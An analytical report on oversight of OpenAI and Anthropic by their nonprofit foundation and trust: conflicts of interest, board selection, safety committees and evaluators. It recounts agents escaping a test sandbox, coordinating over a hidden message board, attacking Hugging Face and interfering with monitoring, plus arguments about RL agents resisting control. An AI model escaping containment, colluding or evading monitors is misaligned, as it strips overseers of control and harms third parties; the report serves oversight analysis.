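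If the Foundation had to follow the 5% payout rule for private foundations, it would have to give away about $10 billion a year, ten times what it planned. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the first grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money". In its defence, the Foundation had received its stake only a few months earlier and had almost no staff, and it cannot easily sell shares in a private company. By June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy, there were $100 million of planned grants for life sciences, more than $130 million for AI resilience and an initial $250 million for work on the economy. The Foundation had yet to pay out much of this.

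The Foundation's choice of grants can show whether it is independent of the company. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic seemed to be paying for their own partnerships from company money, according to Not For Private Gain. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved the company's investors money and left less for other charitable work. The Foundation also intends to fund independent testing of AI models through its AI resilience programme, which raises a harder problem. A tester who finds a fault in OpenAI's latest model may depend for next year's salary on a charity whose wealth is OpenAI stock.

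The Foundation's money could also make its critics more cautious. PICO California, a network of community groups that belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, received $450,000 from the Foundation. Its director told the Chronicle that the grant carried no unusual limits on advocacy and that PICO would stay active in the coalition. There is no sign that this grant silenced PICO, but a group that relied on the Foundation for half its budget might be more hesitant to criticize it. OpenAI had also subpoenaed the internal communications of several critical nonprofits as part of its court fight with Elon Musk. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's advisory commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

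### Altman's investments

Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI. He confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through the startup investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He has much more money in companies that do business with OpenAI. A document shown at the Musk trial in May 2026 listed his holdings in nine of them, worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

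| Company | What it does | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helion Energy | Developing nuclear fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | Computer chips for AI | $3.2 million |

Critics have paid a lot of attention to Cerebras because its contract with OpenAI is so large. Reuters put it at $10 billion and the *OpenAI Report Card* at $20 billion. The latter also says that D'Angelo and Greg Brockman, too, own shares in Cerebras. But Altman's stake is tiny compared with the rest of his fortune. Helion is a more serious conflict. It has no revenue yet, so a large customer's commitment can greatly raise what investors will pay for its shares.

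According to Reuters, Altman testified that he suggested a partnership with Helion to OpenAI's board in late 2022 and recommended the deal. Helion signed an agreement in 2024 to supply OpenAI with power in the future. Altman told the court that he had been "recused from it on both sides" and had not signed the agreement. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the two companies were discussing a larger arrangement.

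The House Oversight Committee (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote to Altman about a reported proposal for OpenAI to invest roughly $500 million in Helion. The investment would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. If Altman's $1.7 billion stake had risen in proportion, it would have passed $10 billion on paper. Some OpenAI employees reportedly stayed out of an internal chat about the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court.

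Altman described his handling of another deal, with the social media site Reddit, as "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". He had other people in the room during the negotiations, and the board was to approve the final terms. Recusal is a proper response to this kind of conflict, and many wealthy executives rely on it. It works less well if the executive proposed the deal, because the colleagues who take over know what their boss would like. After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI set up an audit committee to review directors' and officers' conflicts, but according to the House Oversight Committee, the company did not disclose the details. The House committee asked for a briefing and for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. Ten Republican state attorneys general separately asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to examine OpenAI's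 documents before it sells shares to the public.

None of this proves that Altman made a bad deal for OpenAI or rushed a model for personal gain. But he is a director of the charity that would order a long pause in AI development. Such a pause would probably reduce demand for new power stations, and his largest listed holding is in a company that hopes to build them.

### The trustees' money and Anthropic's

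Anthropic's trustees are in a much better position here. Their Class T share earns them nothing, and they cannot sell it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. If a delay takes 2% off Anthropic's value, the trust loses nothing. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, but the trust's power over the board does not depend on that stock.

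This protection covers the trustees but may not cover the directors they elect. Listed American companies usually pay directors partly in shares. Trustees with no stake in Anthropic may therefore rely on the votes of directors who have one.

### Who chooses the overseers

Both overseers mostly choose their own members. This prevents investors from taking them over, but it makes the choice of the first members very important, because they pick their successors.

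The OpenAI Foundation's current board grew out of the settlement that ended the crisis of November 2023. Only one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, D'Angelo, has kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and six of the eleven current directors joined after that. Altman had just lost his job to a hostile board and was in a position to influence who joined the next one. This does not show that he selected the new directors, and Christiano would be an unlikely choice for a chief executive who wanted little oversight. OpenAI has promised that only independent directors will sit on the company's nominating committee, which should limit Altman's influence over future appointments to the company's board. Not For Private Gain could not confirm who is on the committee.

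Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023 after a search of about a year. The trustees now consult the company when they elect successors. This is reasonable, since the company may know of a conflict of interest that they have missed, but it also gives managers a chance to discourage a difficult candidate. Trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who wants to stay needs the approval of her fellow trustees each year, though not of Anthropic's managers.

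The company has more control over one of the trust's seats on the board. According to Head Topics, the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, who might cast the deciding vote. The trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth director, and the founders will probably control that committee. If she sided with the founders against a pause, the trust might be unable to replace her. In a serious dispute, then, the trust can be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors, so the usual claim that it elects a majority is too generous.

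The founders could fix this by giving up the committee's veto. The trust is supposed to be able to overrule the founders on safety, and for that it needs a fourth director whom they cannot block. The founders might answer that someone acceptable to both sides should hold the deciding vote, which would be sensible if the aim were to settle ordinary business disagreements.

### Friends, colleagues and future employers

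Few people understand advanced AI well, and many of them have worked together. Two of the five senior staff Taylor named in March came to the Foundation from OpenAI, and a third was an early employee there before working elsewhere. The OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the AI resilience programme, so he will help decide which outside researchers get money to look for dangers in systems like those he helped to create. He may be very good at this, because he knows where the weaknesses are likely to be. He has also publicly urged rival labs to test one another's models. But a researcher who thinks OpenAI's whole approach is reckless might reasonably doubt that he would fund her.

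Anthropic's first trustees had close ties of their own. Christiano, who served until 2024, had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI and had once lived in the same house. Another of the five, Zachary Robinson, came from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. Several of Anthropic's founders had moved in the same circles. None of these people owned a share of the company through the trust, and a financial disclosure form would have shown little to worry about. But a trustee would still find it awkward to tell an old friend that his company must lose a billion dollars, and even more awkward to help dismiss him.

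Friendship can sometimes help an overseer. A friend may hear about a problem earlier, and a chief executive may take a warning more seriously from someone whose motives he trusts. The risk to oversight is greatest when all the overseers have the same friends, because each will find it hard to be the first to object. The trust's more recent members, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, come from national security and law. They probably have less to lose socially by opposing the founders, but they will depend more on other people to explain whether a model is dangerous.

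## Whether the overseer knows enough to act in time

An overseer can stop a dangerous step only if somebody tells her it is coming and she can see the evidence, such as test results or logs of what a model did. She also needs people who can judge that evidence, because few directors or trustees can do it alone. All of this has to be in place before the company acts.

Even an honest company may tell its overseer about a danger too late for the overseer to act. Suppose the directors of the Tern Foundation meet every 30 days to discuss safety at Tern Labs, the invented company from earlier sections. An engineer finds a fault that will cause serious harm in 14 days. If she is equally likely to find it on any day of the month, the chance that the directors meet in time is 14 in 30, or about 47%. If her managers spend a week deciding whether to report it, the chance falls to 23%. If the directors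 also met only every three months, it would be about 8%. Tern could mostly solve this by making managers phone a director within a day of certain events, but somebody would have to list those events in advance.

### The committee that can halt a release

At OpenAI this work falls to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. Altman left it in 2024, when OpenAI made it more independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members: Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, the committee has five members, three of whom also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

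All of them serve part-time. Kolter was running the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University when he became chair, and D'Angelo runs Quora. Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there.

The committee has broad formal authority. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it oversees safety and security in developing and deploying models. It can halt a release or require the company to reduce a risk. The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The attorney general gets a copy of this contract, but as of September 2026 OpenAI had not published it or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers in detail.

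The committee's right to information is weaker. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company regularly shares with that board, and any other safety information it gives them. But these terms do not entitle him to hear about a strange test result that managers have not shared with the company's directors.

Most of the evidence also reaches the SSC through managers. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. Large organisations normally work this way, and five part-time directors could not read every test result. But by the time a worry reaches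 them, two groups of OpenAI staff have had the chance to decide it is not serious.

### Two formal delays

In November 2025, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had dealt with particular risks. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

Six months later, on May 12, 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. Nobody at the company had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain.

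The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. A committee that asks for more data delays a release without accusing anyone of recklessness, and a manager who expects the request next time will collect the data earlier. The informal delays also suggest that the members read what they get. Kolter's testimony served OpenAI's interest in showing the jury that its nonprofit was still in charge, but other people could have contradicted his account of events.

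His testimony still leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. His testimony could describe a three-day wait for missing paperwork or a two-month wait to fix a serious danger. And since the company agreed to both requests, nobody knows what would happen if the company refused.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

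In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. They had begun using an unsanctioned message board on May 12, which happened to be the day of Kolter's testimony.

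The table lists what happened and whether there is public evidence that the SSC knew at the time. Most of the dates come from Not For Private Gain. The dates of the attack and OpenAI's discovery come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Public evidence that the SSC knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | An OpenAI team notices agents from separate tests exchanging messages, but does not understand the significance | None |
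| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advise that stopping it is not required | None |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the message board | None |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | None |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | None |
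| July 20–21 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells the public | None |
| By early September | OpenAI says the SSC will oversee its investigation | Yes |

The committee may have been informed even though there is no public evidence of it. For example, somebody may have phoned Kolter on June 27. Not For Private Gain looked for signs of the committee's involvement but could not determine whether the committee had played any part before the attack or had even heard of the earlier failures.

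An alert in May would probably have achieved little, because the team that saw the messages did not know what they meant. June 27 was a better opportunity, because the attack was still two weeks away and staff had already connected the activity to a particular test. But if the committee had asked whether to stop the test, it would probably have heard from the same staff, who thought stopping was unnecessary. It would have needed its own expert to disagree with them.

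The committee's best opportunity to intervene may have been the restart on July 7. If OpenAI had needed the committee's consent to resume, a director could have asked why the server had crashed and withheld consent until somebody knew, without having to spot anything technical.

OpenAI called the incident a possible loss-of-control "warning shot" and admitted that the monitors meant to read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. It says it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that for weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem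 every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

According to both accounts, OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. A better reporting line to the SSC could not have helped that weekend, because the managers had nothing to report. If the committee failed, it did so earlier, by not asking whether the monitors covered tests of the most capable models. A part-time director could have asked this without knowing anything about the particular test.

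### The reviews and the pauses afterwards

Three outside researchers, two from the testing nonprofit METR and one from another AI safety group, investigated the incident. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Reading one message or file a minute for six eight-hour days, the three together would have covered about 8,600 of the 70,000, or an eighth. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The SSC would have the same difficulty with an incident of this size, and its members have less time.

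OpenAI sensibly had the SSC oversee the company's own investigation, since managers had made the decisions being investigated. But the investigation should also cover what the committee knew and whether it should have asked more. Someone outside the committee needs to judge that part, because its members cannot do so impartially.

On August 18 OpenAI announced new safeguards and steps to slow its training. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. It has since paused training again and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites both as examples of OpenAI pacing its work. These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI can stop when its managers want to. They are weaker evidence of the Foundation's control, because it is unclear whether the SSC asked for any of them or approved the August restart. The two delays that Kolter described happened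 before these events.

California's lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also wants court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The lawsuit could push the Foundation's directors to learn more about what happens inside the company. It could also make them more careful about what they put in writing, which would be bad for a committee that needs frank reports.

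### Dangers that come before release

The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so a committee that only reviewed models before release would have been too late. One of the two models that OpenAI initially said were involved had not been released. A model in training can damage other people's systems if it reaches the internet. A model that employees use at work may have access to the company's code and passwords before the public has heard of it.

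OpenAI's written safeguards have been weakest at these earlier stages. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capabilities needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. Only a model that reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI first put a model at that level for cybersecurity in September 2026. Some of its commitments on internal use also lack legal force. In May 2026 it published a second policy to comply with California and EU law, and it can face penalties in California for breaking that policy. Not For Private Gain says the second policy is narrower and largely applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* presents the two policies as working together.

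The SSC's mandate includes development, so it may already have the authority to stop a dangerous test. But an internal test may not prompt a review the way a release does. Before a launch, someone prepares the safety evidence and asks for a decision, while engineers can resume an internal evaluation without asking the Foundation.

In November, OpenAI said that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. The SSC's role in the process is still vague. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, so managers could presumably leave the committee out and still follow the policy.

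There are also too many incidents for any committee to study them all. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents of varying severity between them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If a committee lets managers choose which incidents to pass on, it will see only those they consider serious. It could instead list a few events that staff must always report within a day. The list should include any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems and any case of agents interfering with their own monitoring. OpenAI reported in early October that it had found such interference by agents in internal use, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in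 new lawsuit*.

### What Anthropic's trustees can find out

Anthropic's trust has no committee like the SSC and no known power to halt a release itself. It relies on the directors it elects, so it matters both what those directors know and what they are allowed to tell the trustees.

Directors are better placed than observers to get information. Under Delaware law a director can inspect a company's books and records for purposes related to her job. An observer can't count on that much access, and Kolter and Christiano, the two AI researchers on the OpenAI Foundation's board, are only observers at OpenAI Group. But a director has to know what to look for. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, its board's safety and risk committee had two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan knows from medicine how a company weighs a product's benefits against its harms, which is useful, but neither member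 is an AI researcher, so the committee probably relies heavily on Anthropic's own scientists.

The trustees are entitled to less information. The certificate that loops examined before the listing gave them a right to advance notice of only a few major steps, and the known examples do not include training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Any wider right to information would probably be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026. The agreement might also settle whether the trustees can hire technical advisers at Anthropic's expense, and whether the directors they elect may give them confidential test results. None of the three trustees serving in January was an AI safety researcher, so they would need such advisers in any serious dispute.

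On July 30, Anthropic published an investigation of three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. If it also published the dates on which the safety committee and the trustees first heard of each case, outsiders could judge whether both bodies get such information soon enough to act on it.

### Staff and lawyers for the overseer

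The OpenAI Foundation could fix its shortage of staff almost immediately. California's memorandum entitles it to people and resources from OpenAI Group free of charge, including access to advanced research and AI models. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

Even so, as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor indicated at the Musk trial that the Foundation had no staff working on AI safety research. The agreement that sets out what the company must provide is not public, so the committee may have help that has not been disclosed.

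The Foundation could afford its own specialists. Hiring 20 at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, 2% of what it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale giving. But most people who understand OpenAI's newest models already work for OpenAI, and an expert who stays outside will soon be out of date. Employees borrowed from OpenAI would know the systems, but they would be checking the work of managers who may later decide their promotions. The committee could combine the two, with a permanent head paid by the Foundation and several engineers on loan for a year. The engineers would report only to the committee and have a guaranteed job to return to.

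The committee should also have its own lawyer. It is unclear whether even the full Foundation board has one who does not also advise the company. Somebody has to decide whether restarting a test counts as a "safety and security" matter, since that determines both whether the committee has an approval right and whether directors must ignore profit. The company may prefer a narrow reading of that phrase, and its lawyers represent the company. The Californian lawsuit makes this more urgent, because the Foundation's best defence might be that the company never told it about the warnings.

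### A direct line from the safety teams

A safety researcher who thinks her managers are making a mistake should be able to tell the SSC without their permission. In 2024 OpenAI promised that the SSC would have "regular engagement" with representatives of the company's safety and security teams. That is useful, but it does not give individual researchers the right to contact the committee in private, and managers may choose the representatives.

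OpenAI has since moved its safety teams closer to the people who build its models. When Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left in July 2026, OpenAI put the safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in the design of models and products, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. An earlier say is useful because faults are easier to fix during design than just before a launch. But a safety team that reports to a research executive also has a harder time objecting to research, which makes a separate channel to the Foundation more valuable.

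In October, David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned and published his objections in a letter in The Atlantic. He wrote that the company's "culture is broken" and that AI labs should work more like nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection stop one person's error from becoming a disaster. It would be useful to know whether he had told the SSC this and what it did. If he had no good way to do so, the committee missed the views of someone who had seen more of OpenAI's launches than most of its members had.

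### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In principle this would help the overseer act in time, because embedded evaluators could hear of a danger early, look at the evidence directly, and have the skill to judge it.

OpenAI had already tried a small version. From July 21 to August 11, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each placed one researcher inside the company to examine its internal monitoring. They worked on OpenAI's devices, with an escort, and had access to code, documents and some technical staff. In three weeks they found several weaknesses that the company then had to fix, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received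 a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose what it had cut.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The table takes their tasks from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the limits mostly from Mother Jones.

| Evaluator | Task | Known limits |
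| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI picks the staff it may interview and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
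| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company so much control. In many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of the evaluators' teams. Zvi Mowshowitz is more positive in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thinks all four are good choices and is glad OpenAI did this without being forced to, but he agrees that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact that AI companies signed with President Trump in September.

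Mowshowitz's view seems about right. AI companies have good reason to worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, so some limits are reasonable. The terms on publication have improved since the summer. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings it merely dislikes, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. The control over interviews is harder to defend, because evaluators especially need to meet employees with serious doubts, and a manager may leave those employees off the list.

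Anthropic made the larger promise first, but its progress is less clear. The same details will show whether it has kept the promise: who chooses the evaluators, whom they can talk to, and what they can publish.

Neither promise ensures that the evaluators' findings reach the overseer. It is unclear whether the SSC received the 61-page report from the summer, or whether it will see Apollo's evidence before OpenAI asks for cuts. If a company hires the evaluators and receives their reports, its managers may become better informed while the foundation above it learns only what the public does. The OpenAI Foundation could use its right to the company's resources to ask for every unredacted report on the day the managers get it, and for an hour alone with the people who wrote it.

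## When the overseers fear the outcome

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The same day, he published an estimate that rapid progress in AI has a 4% chance of leading to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control over the next year, and a 15% chance over the next three years.

Christiano said the numbers were subjective beliefs with no precise model behind them, but they imply that he expects the danger to grow. A steady risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years. To reach 15%, the risk would have to average nearly 6% in the second and third years.

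### Why Christiano joined OpenAI

Christiano fears what could happen once AI systems do AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might fully automate this research within 18 months, while he thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once the research is automated, each improvement would produce better automated researchers, who would make the next improvement faster. He thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

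Christiano also worries about developers' use of reinforcement learning, which trains AI agents to get as much reward as they can by rewarding good results. Such an agent might learn to gather power, resist human control and hide what it has done, if doing so earns more reward. He thinks recent incidents suggest that this is more than a theory. If developers build superintelligence before they get much better at alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and he says most people could die.

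Several steps in this argument could fail. A shortage of computer chips might slow the automated researchers, or each new discovery might be harder to make than the last. Christiano calls the evidence on this very uncertain, which is presumably one reason his estimate is only 15%.

He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He did not mean his decision to endorse or criticize OpenAI's safety practices in particular. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

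Christiano kept his job at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will stay out of its work on OpenAI and its evaluations of any company's models. The wider recusal makes sense, because otherwise he could be testing the competitors of a company he helps to oversee. But the public loses his help with government tests of whether AI models threaten national security, and few people have the skills to replace him.

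The press noticed how unusual his statement was. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reported it as a warning from inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) linked the appointment to AI leaders' growing alarm that progress was outrunning safety. The *OpenAI Report Card*, however, said the timing of the appointment looked like a "PR move" during an uproar over OpenAI's safety record. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) grouped it with other AI companies' hires of officials and reported a suspicion that the companies wanted to influence regulation.

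### The case for a worried overseer

A veto is of little use in the hands of someone who sees no danger. Suppose that Tern Labs, the invented company from earlier sections, has a new model that might cause an accident costing the public $100 billion. Three more months of tests would cost Tern $200 million and would catch half of all dangerous models. If *p* is the chance that this model is dangerous, waiting is worthwhile when

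0.5 × *p* × $100 billion > $200 million,

which means when *p* is above 0.4%. A director who puts the chance at 0.1% should release the model. One who puts it at 4% should wait, because the tests would prevent $2 billion of expected harm. Both directors may be honest, independent and well informed, and both may take their legal duties seriously. But if the whole board agrees with the first director, Tern will never hold back a model like this one.

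People who worry about AI have also usually studied the problem. Christiano, for example, has worked on alignment for about a decade. A director who has never thought AI was dangerous has had little reason to learn what a dangerous test result looks like.

In a mature industry, a safety inspector can do her job well without being afraid. A boiler inspector, for example, compares a valve with a published standard. Developers of advanced AI have no comparable standard for how safe a model must be, so an overseer's own view of the danger has a large effect on her decisions. If governments and researchers agree on good standards, it will matter less whether the overseer is worried.

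The Tern example also shows a drawback of appointing worried people. The director who puts the danger at 4% should wait for the tests even if they would catch only a little over 5% of dangerous models. She has a reason to support almost any proposed test, so she may not be very good at telling useful tests from useless ones.

### Fear can create more competitors

Worry about how other people would build AI helped create several of the companies now racing to build it. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later came out in their legal dispute, Sam Altman argued that humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI and that somebody other than Google should do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted a company that put more emphasis on safety. Musk, who had left OpenAI's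 board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023 and also said he wanted to build a safer alternative.

Even a careful new lab puts pressure on the others by hiring some of their researchers and competing for the same customers, and they may cut their testing short to stay ahead. Its safety research can also have commercial uses. At OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. He was working on alignment, but the method also made ChatGPT much more useful and helped start the boom that followed. Christiano has argued that the research was still worth doing and that it sped up AI progress only modestly.

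In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a more general problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people want to do good and any one of them can take a certain step alone. Each estimates the value of the step and acts if it looks positive, but some estimates will be too high and others too low. Whether the step is taken therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong.

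Ten funders might each consider starting a "safer" AI lab that would in fact do harm. In this example, the lab's true value is below zero by one standard deviation, the typical size of a funder's error in judging it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each funder has a 16% chance of thinking the lab is a good idea. The chance that all ten decide against it is 0.84^10, or about 18%. So there is about an 82% chance that at least one starts the lab, even though most of the funders will probably judge it correctly.

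They can do much better by changing the rule for acting. The table compares the harmful lab with a good one, whose true value is one standard deviation above zero.

| Rule | Chance that somebody starts the harmful lab | Chance that somebody starts the good lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any funder acts if her estimate is above zero | 82% | almost 100% |
| Any funder acts, but only if her estimate is above 1.1 standard deviations | 16% | 99.8% |
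| At least six of the ten must favour the lab | 0.2% | 98.7% |

Bostrom and his co-authors recommended something close to the last rule. They said people in this position should talk to each other, and anyone who is almost alone in wanting to act should usually defer to the group. In this example, people would lose very little by deferring, since nearly every good lab would still go ahead.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic can reply that other companies would have built advanced AI anyway. Google had the money and the researchers. A careful competitor can also publish safety research, hold back a risky model and show the industry that customers will accept safeguards. This defence seems stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because OpenAI and Google were already competing when Anthropic was founded in 2021, while Google's DeepMind had few serious rivals when OpenAI was founded in 2015.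 But Anthropic now helps set the pace of AI development, so the same argument will not excuse everything it does next.

Because of the curse, anyone who plans to start a safer lab should ask why other people with similar worries have decided against it. This doesn't prove that either company was a mistake. Nobody knows the true value of starting them, and the ten funders judge independently, whereas the real founders and donors mostly knew one another. An overseer who joins an existing lab, as Christiano did when he joined OpenAI's board, largely avoids the problem because joining doesn't create a new competitor.

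### Fear of rivals can make a veto useless

A worried overseer may also fear other companies more than her own. Suppose a director of the Tern Foundation has to decide whether to stop Tern's most advanced work. The numbers here are invented. She thinks there is a 10% risk of catastrophe if Tern continues. If Tern stops and a careless rival takes the lead, the risk is 15%. If Tern stops and the others stop too, it is 5%. With *q* as the chance that the rival takes the lead, stopping leaves a risk of

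15% × *q* + 5% × (1 − *q*) = 5% + 10% × *q*.

This is less than 10% only if *q* is below one half. If she thinks the rival has a 60% chance of taking the lead, stopping would raise the risk to 11%, so she should let Tern continue with work that she believes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Her decision is very sensitive to the numbers. The table changes some of them and keeps the risk at 5% if everyone stops.

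| Risk if Tern continues | Risk if the rival leads | Stopping helps if the chance of the rival leading is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 10% | 12% | 71% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 8% | 15% | 30% |

If she puts the chance of the rival leading at 40%, she should stop Tern in the first two rows and let it continue in the last two. Nobody can measure these risks well enough to tell whether a rival's is 15% or 30%. Tern's managers can win the argument by exaggerating how reckless the rival is, how close it is, or how careful Tern is. They may exaggerate without lying, since people tend to think well of their own work.

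OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions gives little protection here. Fear of a dangerous rival is a safety reason, so a director may lawfully consider it, even if the manager who raised it was mainly thinking of revenue.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made an argument of this kind in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. He said the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need for defences against other AI. He wanted powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He also warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and found the idea of racing at all costs absurd. The warning is sensible, but he doesn't say how to distinguish justified haste from recklessness, and an overseer would have to decide that.

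Anthropic has a similar difficulty. Mowshowitz concluded from its registration statement that the company will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down alone, because it thinks pacing has to happen across the whole industry. He also reported that the company says it will lose to competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the process Christiano fears most, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If Anthropic's trustees accept this claim, they will find it very hard to oppose what may be the most dangerous part of the company's plan. Amodei sounded less conditional on the day of the listing, when he promised to pace training and release for as long as safety requires.

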